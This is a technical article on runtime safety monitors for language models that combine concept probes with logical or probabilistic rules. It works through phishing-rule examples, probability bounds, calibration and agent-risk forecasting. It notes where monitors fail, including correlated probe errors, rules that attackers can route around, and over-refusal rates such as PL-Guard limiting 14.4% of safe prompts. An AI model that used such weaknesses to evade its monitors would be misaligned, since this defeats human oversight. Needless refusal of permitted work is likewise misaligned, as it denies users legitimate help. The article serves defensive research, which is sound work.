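# Safety monitors built from concept probes and probabilistic rules

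## Monitors built from concept probes and rules, and the single classifiers they compete with

A runtime monitor is a system that checks an AI model's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions during use and can raise an alarm when something looks unsafe. Companies run such monitors alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. The monitor is usually a single classifier, trained on harmful and harmless conversations to produce one score for "unsafe". A composed monitor instead uses several small detectors, which each score one named concept, such as "making a threat", and a rule layer, whose written logical or probabilistic rules determine from those scores whether to raise an alarm.

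Splitting a monitor into concept probes and rules lets a person read the rules and see which concepts set off an alarm. However, the named concepts may leave out something that matters, or a probe may measure something other than its name suggests. Both this design and a single classifier can use the model's activations as input.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand) and passes it to the next layer. These vectors, called activations, hold much information about what the text means, but their individual numbers rarely correspond to a concept that a person would recognise, as *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) points out.

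A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the language model, which stays unchanged, and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. A conversation has many tokens and so many scores, which the developer has to pool somehow. Averaging can drown a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore designed probes for Google's model that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text.

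The same training method produces a concept probe or a single classifier, depending on the labels. If every threatening sentence in the training set is also rude, a probe for threats may learn to detect rudeness instead. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) addresses this problem by generating pairs of examples with matching sentence structure, so that the probe can't rely on phrasing to predict the label. When the researchers randomised the training data, performance dropped sharply. They took this as a sign that the probe was finding the concept in the activations, though they acknowledge that the probe itself may account for some of the accuracy.

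Once trained, the probe runs while the model works, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers some action. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for live probing, offers two ways to do this. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request before the next token appears. An asynchronous probe processes a separate queue, which adds no delay to the response but means it can't stop the request immediately. An inline probe can also time out, so the operator must decide beforehand whether to let unchecked text through. The triggered action can be a further check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on one probe, so that low scores pass, high scores count as attacks, and a language model that takes more compute judges the cases in between.

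### A rule for phishing

*GAVEL*, a rule-based monitor from Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), has a rule to catch a model that is writing phishing messages, which trick people into clicking malicious links or giving up private information. The rule fires when the model is creating content AND that content tells someone to click, to hand something over, or to reveal personal information.

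Suppose a user asks for a fake bank notice with a link to "verify your account". The detectors for creating content and for telling someone to click both give high scores, so the rule triggers an alarm. If the user asks whether a link in an email is safe to click, the model is not creating content in the relevant sense, so the rule does not trigger. But a shop's newsletter that invites customers to click through to the spring sale also triggers the alarm, because the rule has no condition for deception. Anyone who reads the rule can see this and propose another condition, such as that the text poses as an institution.

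Rozenfeld and colleagues print the rule both as a formula and in a more readable form, but the two don't match. The formula has "provide/give" where the readable form has "grant", which their list treats as a separate concept. The list also defines personal information as a topic, so the personal information condition, taken literally, holds whenever sensitive personal data is present, whether or not anyone has been asked to reveal it.

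A single classifier for the same job would learn from a few thousand phishing conversations and a few thousand innocent ones. It might pick up on deception, which the rule lacks, or on bank names, urgent wording, or some quirk in how the developers generated their data. It would probably let newsletters pass if the innocent examples included enough of them. When it raises an alarm, the operator sees a number such as 0.93 and has to work out the reason from the conversation.

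### A grid of designs

Composed monitors differ in where their concept scores come from and in how they turn those scores into a decision. The scores can come from probes, from classifiers that take only the text as input, or from a language model prompted with a question about each condition. They can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many, though not all, match a concept people can name.

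The simplest way to combine concept scores is with Boolean rules (AND, OR, NOT). These rules need hard scores, which mark each concept as present or absent. Weighted or probabilistic rules allow for exceptions and can use soft scores between 0 and 1. A learned head is another small model, trained on the scores, that replaces written rules.

Several systems apply Boolean rules to activations. GAVEL is one, although its detector is a single small recurrent network that scores all its concepts together rather than a separate probe for each. *JBShield* (2025) flags a prompt as a jailbreak, an attempt to get round a model's safeguards, only if a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept both pass their thresholds. The earlier *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) lets developers write if-then rules that change the model's behaviour when its activations meet a condition.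 *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) applies Boolean and counting rules to sparse-autoencoder features. Spanioli and David take a similar approach but use software to find the rules in labelled data.

Most monitors with weighted rules apply them to something other than concept probes. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies them to the outputs of text classifiers, and *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies them to conditions that a language model and software tools have marked true or false. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fully probabilistic rule program. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains a learned head over probes at several layers, but those probes all predict the same outcome, so the result is closer to a single classifier.

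| Source of the scores | Boolean or counting rules | Weighted or probabilistic rules | Learned head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors on activations | Rozenfeld and colleagues; *JBShield*; *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* | None found for language models | *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (one target, several layers) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Aswal and Hudelot; Spanioli and David | – | Logistic regression, the baseline in Spanioli and David |
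| Text classifiers | – | Kang and Li | – |
| Checks by a language model or tools | – | Chen and colleagues; Chatterji and colleagues | – |

No published language-model monitor seems to combine activation probes with a fully probabilistic rule layer. Seven searches of arXiv had found none as of early December 2026. The searches did not cover company blogs or the news, so an unpublicised or purely commercial system could exist. Evidence on this exact design therefore has to come from similar monitors.

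PL-Guard comes closest on the rule side. For each condition, a language model reads the request and the draft answer, and the system compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. It feeds the resulting scores into ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts. Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. It cut the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful help from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary language-model judge. But it also led the model to refuse or needlessly limit its answer on 14.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Because one error rate fell and the other rose, we can't tell from this comparison whether the rules made the monitor better or just stricter. Probe outputs could replace the True/False scores without changing the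 rule program. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) had already used ProbLog to compute how safe an agent's possible actions are. On the probe side, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, describes Logic Tensor Probes, which apply logical constraints to a language model's representations for analysis rather than live monitoring.

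The closest match overall to this kind of monitor works on images. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) trained separate networks to recognise the type, colour and shape of German traffic signs. They combined the outputs in a Markov logic network, a probability model in which each rule has a weight and situations that satisfy heavier rules are more likely. One rule links stop signs to red octagons. They used the system to detect images unlike the training data. On AUROC, a ranking measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the rules alone scored 86.2%. When linear classifiers on top of one shared network supplied the concepts instead, the score fell to 53.6%.

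That second arrangement looks a lot like concept probes, which all use the activations of one model. Kirchheim and Ortmeier suspected that detectors with shared parameters would make correlated errors, and consistency rules like theirs catch an odd image only when the detectors contradict one another. The phishing rule looks for concepts that occur together, so it does not depend on contradictions in the same way. I would not assume a drop of the same size in harm monitors, but the drop is a good reason to check whether concept probes make correlated errors.

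### Criteria and measures

Composed monitors could beat single classifiers on auditability, robustness or held-out accuracy, and each of these needs a definition that an experiment can check.

Auditability is how well someone with access to a monitor's alarms and written parts can tell why it fired, spot alarms that fired for a bad reason, and predict what an edit would change. A rule that looks readable may still fail a fair test of auditability. Such a test plants faults in a batch of alarms, then gives some auditors the conversation, the concept scores and the rule, and others only the conversation and a single score. It measures how many faults each group finds, and how fast.

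A monitor is robust if it still performs well under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the monitor and the data it processes in use. Testers keep the threshold fixed, switch to longer prompts, another language, or attackers who adapt to the monitor, and measure how much detection falls and false alarms rise.

Held-out accuracy is a monitor's accuracy on new examples that come from familiar sources but that its builders did not use to train detectors, set thresholds or write rules. Someone who drafts a rule after reading the test conversations has in effect trained on them. For a fair comparison, a rule-based monitor and a single classifier also need the same access to the model. Across 24 tasks, Spanioli and David's short rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a classifier over about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features. But the rules could use every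 layer and token, while the classifier had only the last token at one layer. When restricted to that same input, rules of up to five logic gates scored 7.6 points below the classifier.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when unsafe cases are rare, so most studies report other measures. Take an invented monitor that checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
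| Alarm | 90 | 99 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe, and flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 99 of the safe ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of unsafe conversations it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe conversations it flags, is 1%. More than half of its 189 alarms are still false, because safe conversations are so much more common. Operators therefore set a false-alarm budget, the highest FPR they will accept, and compare monitors by their TPR within it.

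Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would tolerate.

A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of conversations that score 0.8 should be unsafe. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Calibration can also break when only the mix of cases changes. In the table, 48% of alarms are correct, but 99% would be if there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations and the TPR and FPR stayed the same. With a single classifier, the operator can compensate by resetting the threshold. Miscalibration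 is a bigger problem for a probabilistic rule layer, because it calculates with the concept scores as if they were true probabilities.

### The case for each design

Advocates of single classifiers point to their low cost and their results in use. A probe adds almost no cost because it reuses activations the language model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues matched a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe with language-model classifiers, all trained directly on harmfulness. Their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and 1,700 hours of attempted attacks produced no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Direct training also suits domains where the line between harmful and harmless is hard to put into words. Defensive and criminal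 hacking, for example, often involve the same steps. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent classifier on over a million labelled pieces of agent sessions. It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Their system still uses written policy, since a language model labelled the training data by working through a fixed graph of policy questions.

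Advocates of composed monitors object to those broad labels. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures, because it learns the topic along with the offence. With separate concepts for the two, a developer can allow the topic and forbid the combination. Kang and Li add that ordinary guardrails treat related categories, such as self-harm and instructions for self-harm, as unrelated, and that explicit rules can restore the connection. In computer security, defenders have long shared readable detection rules and adapted them to their own networks. Rozenfeld and colleagues want a similar common stock of concepts and rules for AI, so that an operator whose policy changes can edit a line of text without retraining anything, as long as the needed concepts already exist.

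## How the outputs of several probes are combined into one probability

Suppose four probes score a conversation for the phishing rule from Rozenfeld and colleagues, which requires content creation and at least one of three directives. The probes give 0.9 for creating content, 0.5 for telling someone to click, 0.3 for telling them to hand something over, and 0.2 for telling them to reveal personal information. A monitor that turned these into hard scores of 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.6 would discard all three directives and not flag the conversation, even though at least one directive may well be present. Soft scores keep that information, but the four scores alone do not determine the probability of the whole rule, so the rule layer needs a way to calculate it.

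### Independence and the Fréchet bounds

The simplest method treats the concepts as independent. The chance that all three directives are absent is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance of at least one is 0.72. Multiplying this by 0.9, the probability of creating content, gives 0.648.

Suppose 1,000 conversations all receive these four scores, and the scores are calibrated for this group. Then 900 of the conversations involve creating content, 500 involve telling someone to click, 300 involve telling someone to hand something over, and 200 involve telling someone to reveal personal information. Other answers are possible because the number of conversations that satisfy the rule depends on how these groups overlap.

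The probability is lowest when every text with one of the rarer directives also tells someone to click. Only 500 conversations then contain a directive. If these include all 100 that create no content, 400 satisfy the rule, which gives a probability of 0.4. The probability is highest when the directives never overlap. They then cover all 500 + 300 + 200 = 1,000 conversations, so the rule holds whenever the model creates content, which has a probability of 0.9.

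These limits are an instance of the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events A and B:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

Both lines follow from the identity P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). P(A or B) can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. P(A and B) also can't exceed the probability of either event alone. Substituting these limits into the identity gives the second line.

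With an alarm threshold of 0.6, whether this conversation triggers an alarm depends entirely on the independence assumption. The assumption matters less when the probes' scores are close to 0 or 1. With scores of 0.99 for creating content and 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 for the directives, the combined probability lies between 0.97 and 0.99 whatever the overlap, so almost any threshold gives the same decision.

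The independence assumption concerns what remains uncertain after the monitor has processed the conversation. It fails when the directive scores share a source of doubt, but not merely because phishing texts often contain several directives at once. Suppose it is unclear whether a text instructs its reader or only quotes a scam as a warning, with a 0.6 chance that it instructs. If it does, the probability is 5/6 that it tells the reader to click, 1/2 that it tells them to hand something over, and 1/3 that it tells them to reveal information. If it only quotes the scam, it contains no directives. The three directive scores are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the probability of the rule is 0.51 instead of 0.648.

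*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses a traffic light to show the problem with treating concepts as independent. Suppose a vision system must respect the rule that red and green are never on together, but the image leaves open which one is on. A sensible belief would be 50% for red only and 50% for green only. A model that assumes independence has just one probability per light, and setting both to 0.5 gives a 25% chance that both are on. The model can bring that figure to zero only by making one of the lights certainly off. The paper proves that training a network to satisfy logical constraints under this assumption pushes it towards such overconfident answers. The assumption does keep the model small, with n probabilities for n concepts instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. A follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning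 Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), proves that models that assume independence can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts.

Concept probes avoid the training problem if developers train each one on its own labels and not through the rule, but the limit on what separate scores can represent still applies. However, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a rule layer does not have to assume independence. Rule languages can express a shared cause, such as the doubt about quotation described above. Someone then has to supply the extra probabilities, which generally requires conversations labelled for several concepts at once.

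### Summing over possible worlds

Multiplying by hand works for one short rule. A more general method, suited to larger sets of rules, is to go through every combination of true and false concepts. Logicians call each combination a possible world. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, describe how this works in ProbLog, the language that Chatterji and colleagues used for PL-Guard. Each uncertain fact has a probability, and ProbLog treats these facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities that each fact is true or false as it is in that world. The rules determine what else is true in the world, and the probability of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which the alarm rule holds.

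Four concepts give 2⁴ = 16 worlds. The phishing rule holds in seven of them, all with content being created:

| Directives present | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.252 |
| Hand over | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.108 |
| Reveal | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.063 |
| Click, hand over | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.108 |
| Click, reveal | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.063 |
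| Hand over, reveal | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.027 |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.027 |
| Total | | 0.648 |

The total matches the earlier calculation, but summing over worlds also works in cases where simple multiplication gives the wrong answer. Suppose a developer splits the phishing rule into three rules, one for each directive, and each requires content creation. Their probabilities are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Combining them as if they were independent gives 0.671, because this treats "creating content" as three separate events. Summing over worlds still gives 0.648, because content creation is either true or false throughout each world.

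The same sums can also be used to find the likely causes of an alarm. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, the chance of a burglary is 0.1, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, and a neighbour called John may phone if he hears it. Worlds in which John phones have a total probability of 0.196, and those that also include a burglary total 0.07. Once John has phoned, the chance of a burglary is therefore 0.07 / 0.196, or about 36%. In the phishing table, the worlds with a click directive add up to 0.45, so if the rule holds, there is a 69% chance that the text told someone to click. An auditor who receives that figure with the alarm knows which part of the conversation to check first.

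The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as concepts are added, because each new concept doubles the number of worlds, and 30 concepts give more than a billion. Fierens and colleagues reduce the work by first removing facts that don't affect the answer. For example, if nobody asks about a second neighbour, the calculation can leave out whether she heard the alarm. But no known shortcut works for all rule sets. Marra and colleagues note that the exact calculation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a class of counting problems for which no generally fast method is known.

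### Rules with weights

A ProbLog rule is strict: whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion. Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos (2006) introduced, also allows rules with exceptions: a world that violates a weighted rule becomes less probable without becoming impossible. Kang and Li adapt this for R²-Guard by giving every world a value

F(world) = (product of the concept terms) × exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules)

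where each concept contributes its score p if it is true in that world and 1 − p if it is false. The probability of "unsafe" is then

P(unsafe) = (sum of F over worlds where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all worlds)

Suppose a single harm category has a score of 0.7, "unsafe" has a direct score of 0.4, and the rule "category implies unsafe" has weight 2. Only the world where the category is true and "unsafe" is false violates the rule. The other three worlds each gain a factor of exp(2), about 7.39.

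| Category | Unsafe | Product of scores | Factor from the rule | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 7.39 | 2.07 |
| True | False | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| False | True | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 7.39 | 0.89 |
| False | False | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 7.39 | 1.33 |

The two unsafe worlds have a combined value of 2.96 out of 4.71, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.4 to about 0.63.

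The rule also lowers the probability of the category, from 0.7 to 0.53, because the low score for "unsafe" counts as evidence against the category. In this example, the probability of "unsafe" never goes above 0.69, however large the weight, although the wording "category implies unsafe" might suggest that a category score of 0.7 would raise it to at least 0.7. If the direct score for "unsafe" were 0.1, the same rule with weight 2 would raise it only to 0.22. A weighted rule therefore can't be relied on to correct a direct classifier that gives an attack a very low score, and an auditor can't predict the rule's effect from its wording alone.

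Kang and Li's system is a hybrid, because one of its inputs is a trained classifier's direct score for "unsafe". The first factor in the formula multiplies all the scores as if their errors were independent. The rules then add dependence between the concepts, but only the dependence that someone has written into them.

### How circuits cut the cost

A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that reaches the same kind of sum with fewer steps, by sharing intermediate results. For the phishing rule, one such circuit is

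0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)) = 0.648

The innermost bracket covers the texts without a click directive. Of these texts, 0.3 is the share that tell someone to hand something over, and 0.7 × 0.2 is the share that only ask for information. This form needs three multiplications and two additions instead of the seven long products in the table. Software can build the circuit once, before deployment, and then feed in new scores for each conversation.

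The time to evaluate a suitable circuit grows in proportion to its size, but Marra and colleagues warn that in the worst case this size can grow exponentially with the rules. They also describe methods that compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability and progressively narrow them. These methods would suit a monitor well, because it can stop calculating once both bounds are on the same side of the alarm threshold.

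Kang and Li use circuits more loosely. Their software clusters harm categories that are linked by many rules, then applies the Markov logic formula to one cluster at a time. With 20 categories plus "unsafe", the full calculation covers 2²¹ worlds, about 2.1 million. Four clusters of five categories, each with "unsafe" added, need only 4 × 2⁶ = 256. The result can differ slightly from the full calculation. In one of their examples, the full calculation raises "unsafe" from 0.48 to 0.63, while the clustered one raises it to 0.65. Rules that link categories in different clusters are never applied, so the method depends on such rules being rare or unimportant.

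In Kang and Li's tests, the clustered version performed about as well as the full one, and its inference took 6% as long. The total time per prompt fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds, because the text classifiers that supply the scores took most of it. Concept probes take almost no time to run, so in a monitor that uses them, a slow rule layer could easily take longer than any other part.

### When calibrated scores go into a formula

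Even a fast and exact calculation depends on the quality of its input scores. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how errors in separate monitors affect their combined estimate. The paper covers machines steered by neural networks, whose safety could be proved mathematically only under certain assumptions, such as a good starting position. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and a formula combines these estimates into the probability that all the assumptions hold. High scores therefore indicate safety, unlike in a harm monitor.

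Ruchkin and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency. If events that a monitor gives a probability of 0.8 occur 70% of the time, the gap there is 0.1. Conservative calibration error is the largest amount by which the stated probability of safety exceeds the observed frequency, which is the dangerous direction of error. A value of zero or below means the monitor is never overconfident.

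One way to combine two monitor outputs, M₁ and M₂, is to multiply them, which would be exact if the assumptions were independent and the monitors perfectly calibrated. Another is a weighted average w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, in which the monitor with the steadier output gets more weight. Ruchkin and colleagues proved error limits for both. If e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' largest calibration errors, the expected calibration error of the product is at most

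max(4e₁e₂, √(Var(M₁) × Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much an output varies. For two monitors with largest errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the limit is about 0.14. For the weighted average it is never below 0.5, so the guarantee is of little use. This reflects a basic mismatch: when one assumption almost certainly fails, the product falls towards zero, while the average can stay high.

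The proofs require the assumptions to be independent of each other once the combined score is known. Each monitor must also already contain everything the combined score reveals about its own assumption. For the product, knowing the combined score must not make the individual monitors' outputs more variable. The limits cover only two monitors joined by AND. The limit on overconfidence is especially loose, since it is 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

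Ruchkin and colleagues then tested the formulas in two simulations. In the first, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One monitor tracked whether the starting position and sensor noise fell within the range covered by the safety proof, and the other whether the car was moving as the mathematical model predicted. The data came from 2,002 runs. In the second simulation, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. There were 194 runs.

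The researchers calibrated each monitor separately on half the data and tested on the other half. They tried the product, the average, and two methods that learn from joint records of the monitors and the assumptions. One of these is logistic regression, which fits one weight per monitor, and the other is a Bayesian estimate that updates over time. The table shows how well each method predicted actual safety.

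| Method | Car: AUROC | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: conservative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
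| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

The product beat both separate monitors and the weighted average on every measure. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that the learned methods did even better, but their results clearly support this only for the underwater vehicle. On the car, the product ranked safe and unsafe runs better than either learned method and tied with logistic regression on expected error. The Bayesian estimate may have done well on the underwater vehicle partly because it uses the whole history, which the product does not.

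The researchers made the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. This lowered the product's conservative error on the vehicle from 0.184 to −0.08 but nearly tripled its expected error, to 0.31. On the car, the product's conservative error barely changed. The motion monitor had become more cautious on average but less so in its most confident predictions.

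Ruchkin and colleagues expect the independence condition to err on the safe side unless the assumptions fail for a common reason. Concept probes that read the same model's activations may well fail for a common reason. The dangerous direction of error also changes in a harm monitor, because underestimating the probability means missing an attack. If two harmful concepts tend to occur together, the probability of both is higher than the product of their scores, so an AND rule that multiplies the scores underestimates the danger.

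### The best possible combination

How much better could a different formula do with the same scores? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the upper limit. For each pattern of scores s, take the likelihood ratio

L(s) = P(s | unsafe) / P(s | safe)

which compares how common the pattern is among unsafe and safe conversations. The lemma states that for any false-alarm budget, no test based on these scores has a higher true positive rate than one that flags the patterns with the largest ratios until it has used up the budget.

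A small invented example shows why. Suppose a monitor has hard scores for two concepts, "creating content" and "directive":

| Concepts detected | Share of unsafe cases | Share of safe cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Directive only | 25% | 4% | 6.25 |
| Content only | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Neither | 5% | 65% | 0.08 |

Flagging every conversation with a given pattern of concepts raises false alarms on that pattern's share of safe conversations and catches its share of unsafe ones. The best test therefore flags patterns in order of their likelihood ratio, which is the unsafe share divided by the safe share, until it reaches the false-alarm budget. With a budget of 1%, it flags only conversations with both concepts, as the rule "content AND directive" does. With a budget of 5%, it also flags conversations with a directive alone and catches 85% of unsafe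 cases, while the AND rule still catches 60%. A developer who saw these figures could shorten the rule to "directive" and also catch 85%, but no fixed rule can catch more than the likelihood-ratio test within the same budget.

Ranking conversations by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by the probability of "unsafe" given the scores. A rule layer instead computes the probability that the rule holds, which can differ from the probability of "unsafe" even when every probe is perfect, as with the shop newsletter that satisfies the phishing rule. The lemma concerns only the ranking, so if assuming independence made every rule probability too high but left the conversations in the right order, the operator could correct for it by moving the threshold.

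Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio, so a developer has to estimate it from labelled examples. Dividing four soft scores into ten ranges each gives 10,000 patterns, and a few hundred unsafe conversations would leave nearly all of them empty. A learned combination may then fit chance patterns in the sample. A fixed rule avoids that error because it has nothing to estimate, but more data won't correct any mistake in the rule. The fixed rule does better when its mistake reduces accuracy less than the estimation error would. Logistic regression is a compromise, with only five numbers to fit for four scores.

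The evidence that explicit rules reduce the need for training data is thin. Marra and colleagues present the idea as a research hypothesis. In Ruchkin and colleagues' simulations, the learned methods did best on the vehicle, which had about a tenth as many runs as the car. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only the amount of data mattered, but the methods had little to learn because they combined only two scores. Kang and Li found on two datasets that rule weights fitted to simulated scores worked about as well as weights fitted to real examples. Their simulation labels a case unsafe if any category score exceeds 0.5, so the fitted weights mostly imitate a simple OR rule. Real labels apparently added little to that rule, but the underlying classifiers had already been trained on plenty of data.

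### Rules that look ahead

The methods described so far calculate whether a rule holds now. The operator of an agent that acts over many steps may prefer an alarm before the agent reaches an unsafe state. For example, a household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on may be about to break a rule against leaving it unattended for ten minutes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates such risks from records of how an agent usually behaves.

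ProbGuard describes each moment by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "time limit exceeded". Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' stove example, the agent goes from "stove off, in kitchen" to "stove on, in kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each state, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

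To see how the calculation works, suppose that an agent with the stove on turns it off and finishes safely with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the kitchen. Once away, it has an even chance of returning in time. If x is the chance of staying safe in the kitchen and y the chance when away, then

x = 0.8 + 0.2y and y = 0.5x

which gives x = 0.89 and y = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as it leaves, before the time limit has passed.

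Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, with 30 recorded runs per scenario. It warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three scenarios, however, the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of these it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds that a single check takes. Higher thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and to 100% at 0.7, where a warning no longer distinguished unsafe runs from safe ones.

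Wang and colleagues used an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini for household tasks. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also cut completed tasks to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping it left 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% of tasks completed. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the likely next step behind the estimate, so a person could check it too.

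Thirty runs is a small sample for estimating probabilities. The researchers calculate that the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. That guarantee assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If an agent behaves differently after two failed attempts and no condition records the failures, more runs won't correct the estimate. ProbGuard also treats its conditions as known facts. A version with concept probes would have to allow for uncertainty about the current state as well as the future.

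### Where theory stops

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also implies that, with unlimited data and no distribution shift, a composed monitor can't catch more unsafe cases than an ideal single classifier that uses the same activations and has the same limit on false alarms. The monitor calculates its concept scores from these activations, so any test on the scores is also a test on the activations. The best test on the activations must therefore be at least as good as the best test on the scores.

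Real classifiers are not ideal, and the lemma assumes a fixed mix of safe and unsafe conversations. A likelihood ratio estimated from last month's attacks may be inaccurate for next month's, and a rule based on sound general knowledge might hold up better. Marra and colleagues cite encouraging results from structured tasks, where systems that trained networks and rules together generalized better than purely neural systems from short sums to longer ones, and from fewer disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But the rules of arithmetic stay the same for longer numbers, whereas attackers can look for harmful requests that a safety rule does not cover.

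Formal guarantees for a rule layer also hold only if its symbols mean what the rule writer intended. A ProbLog program will correctly calculate the probability of phishing from a score labelled "creating content" even if the probe behind it mostly detects formal wording. Experiments are needed to check whether a score measures what its label suggests, because that depends on the probe and its training data.

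## Information leakage in concept scores

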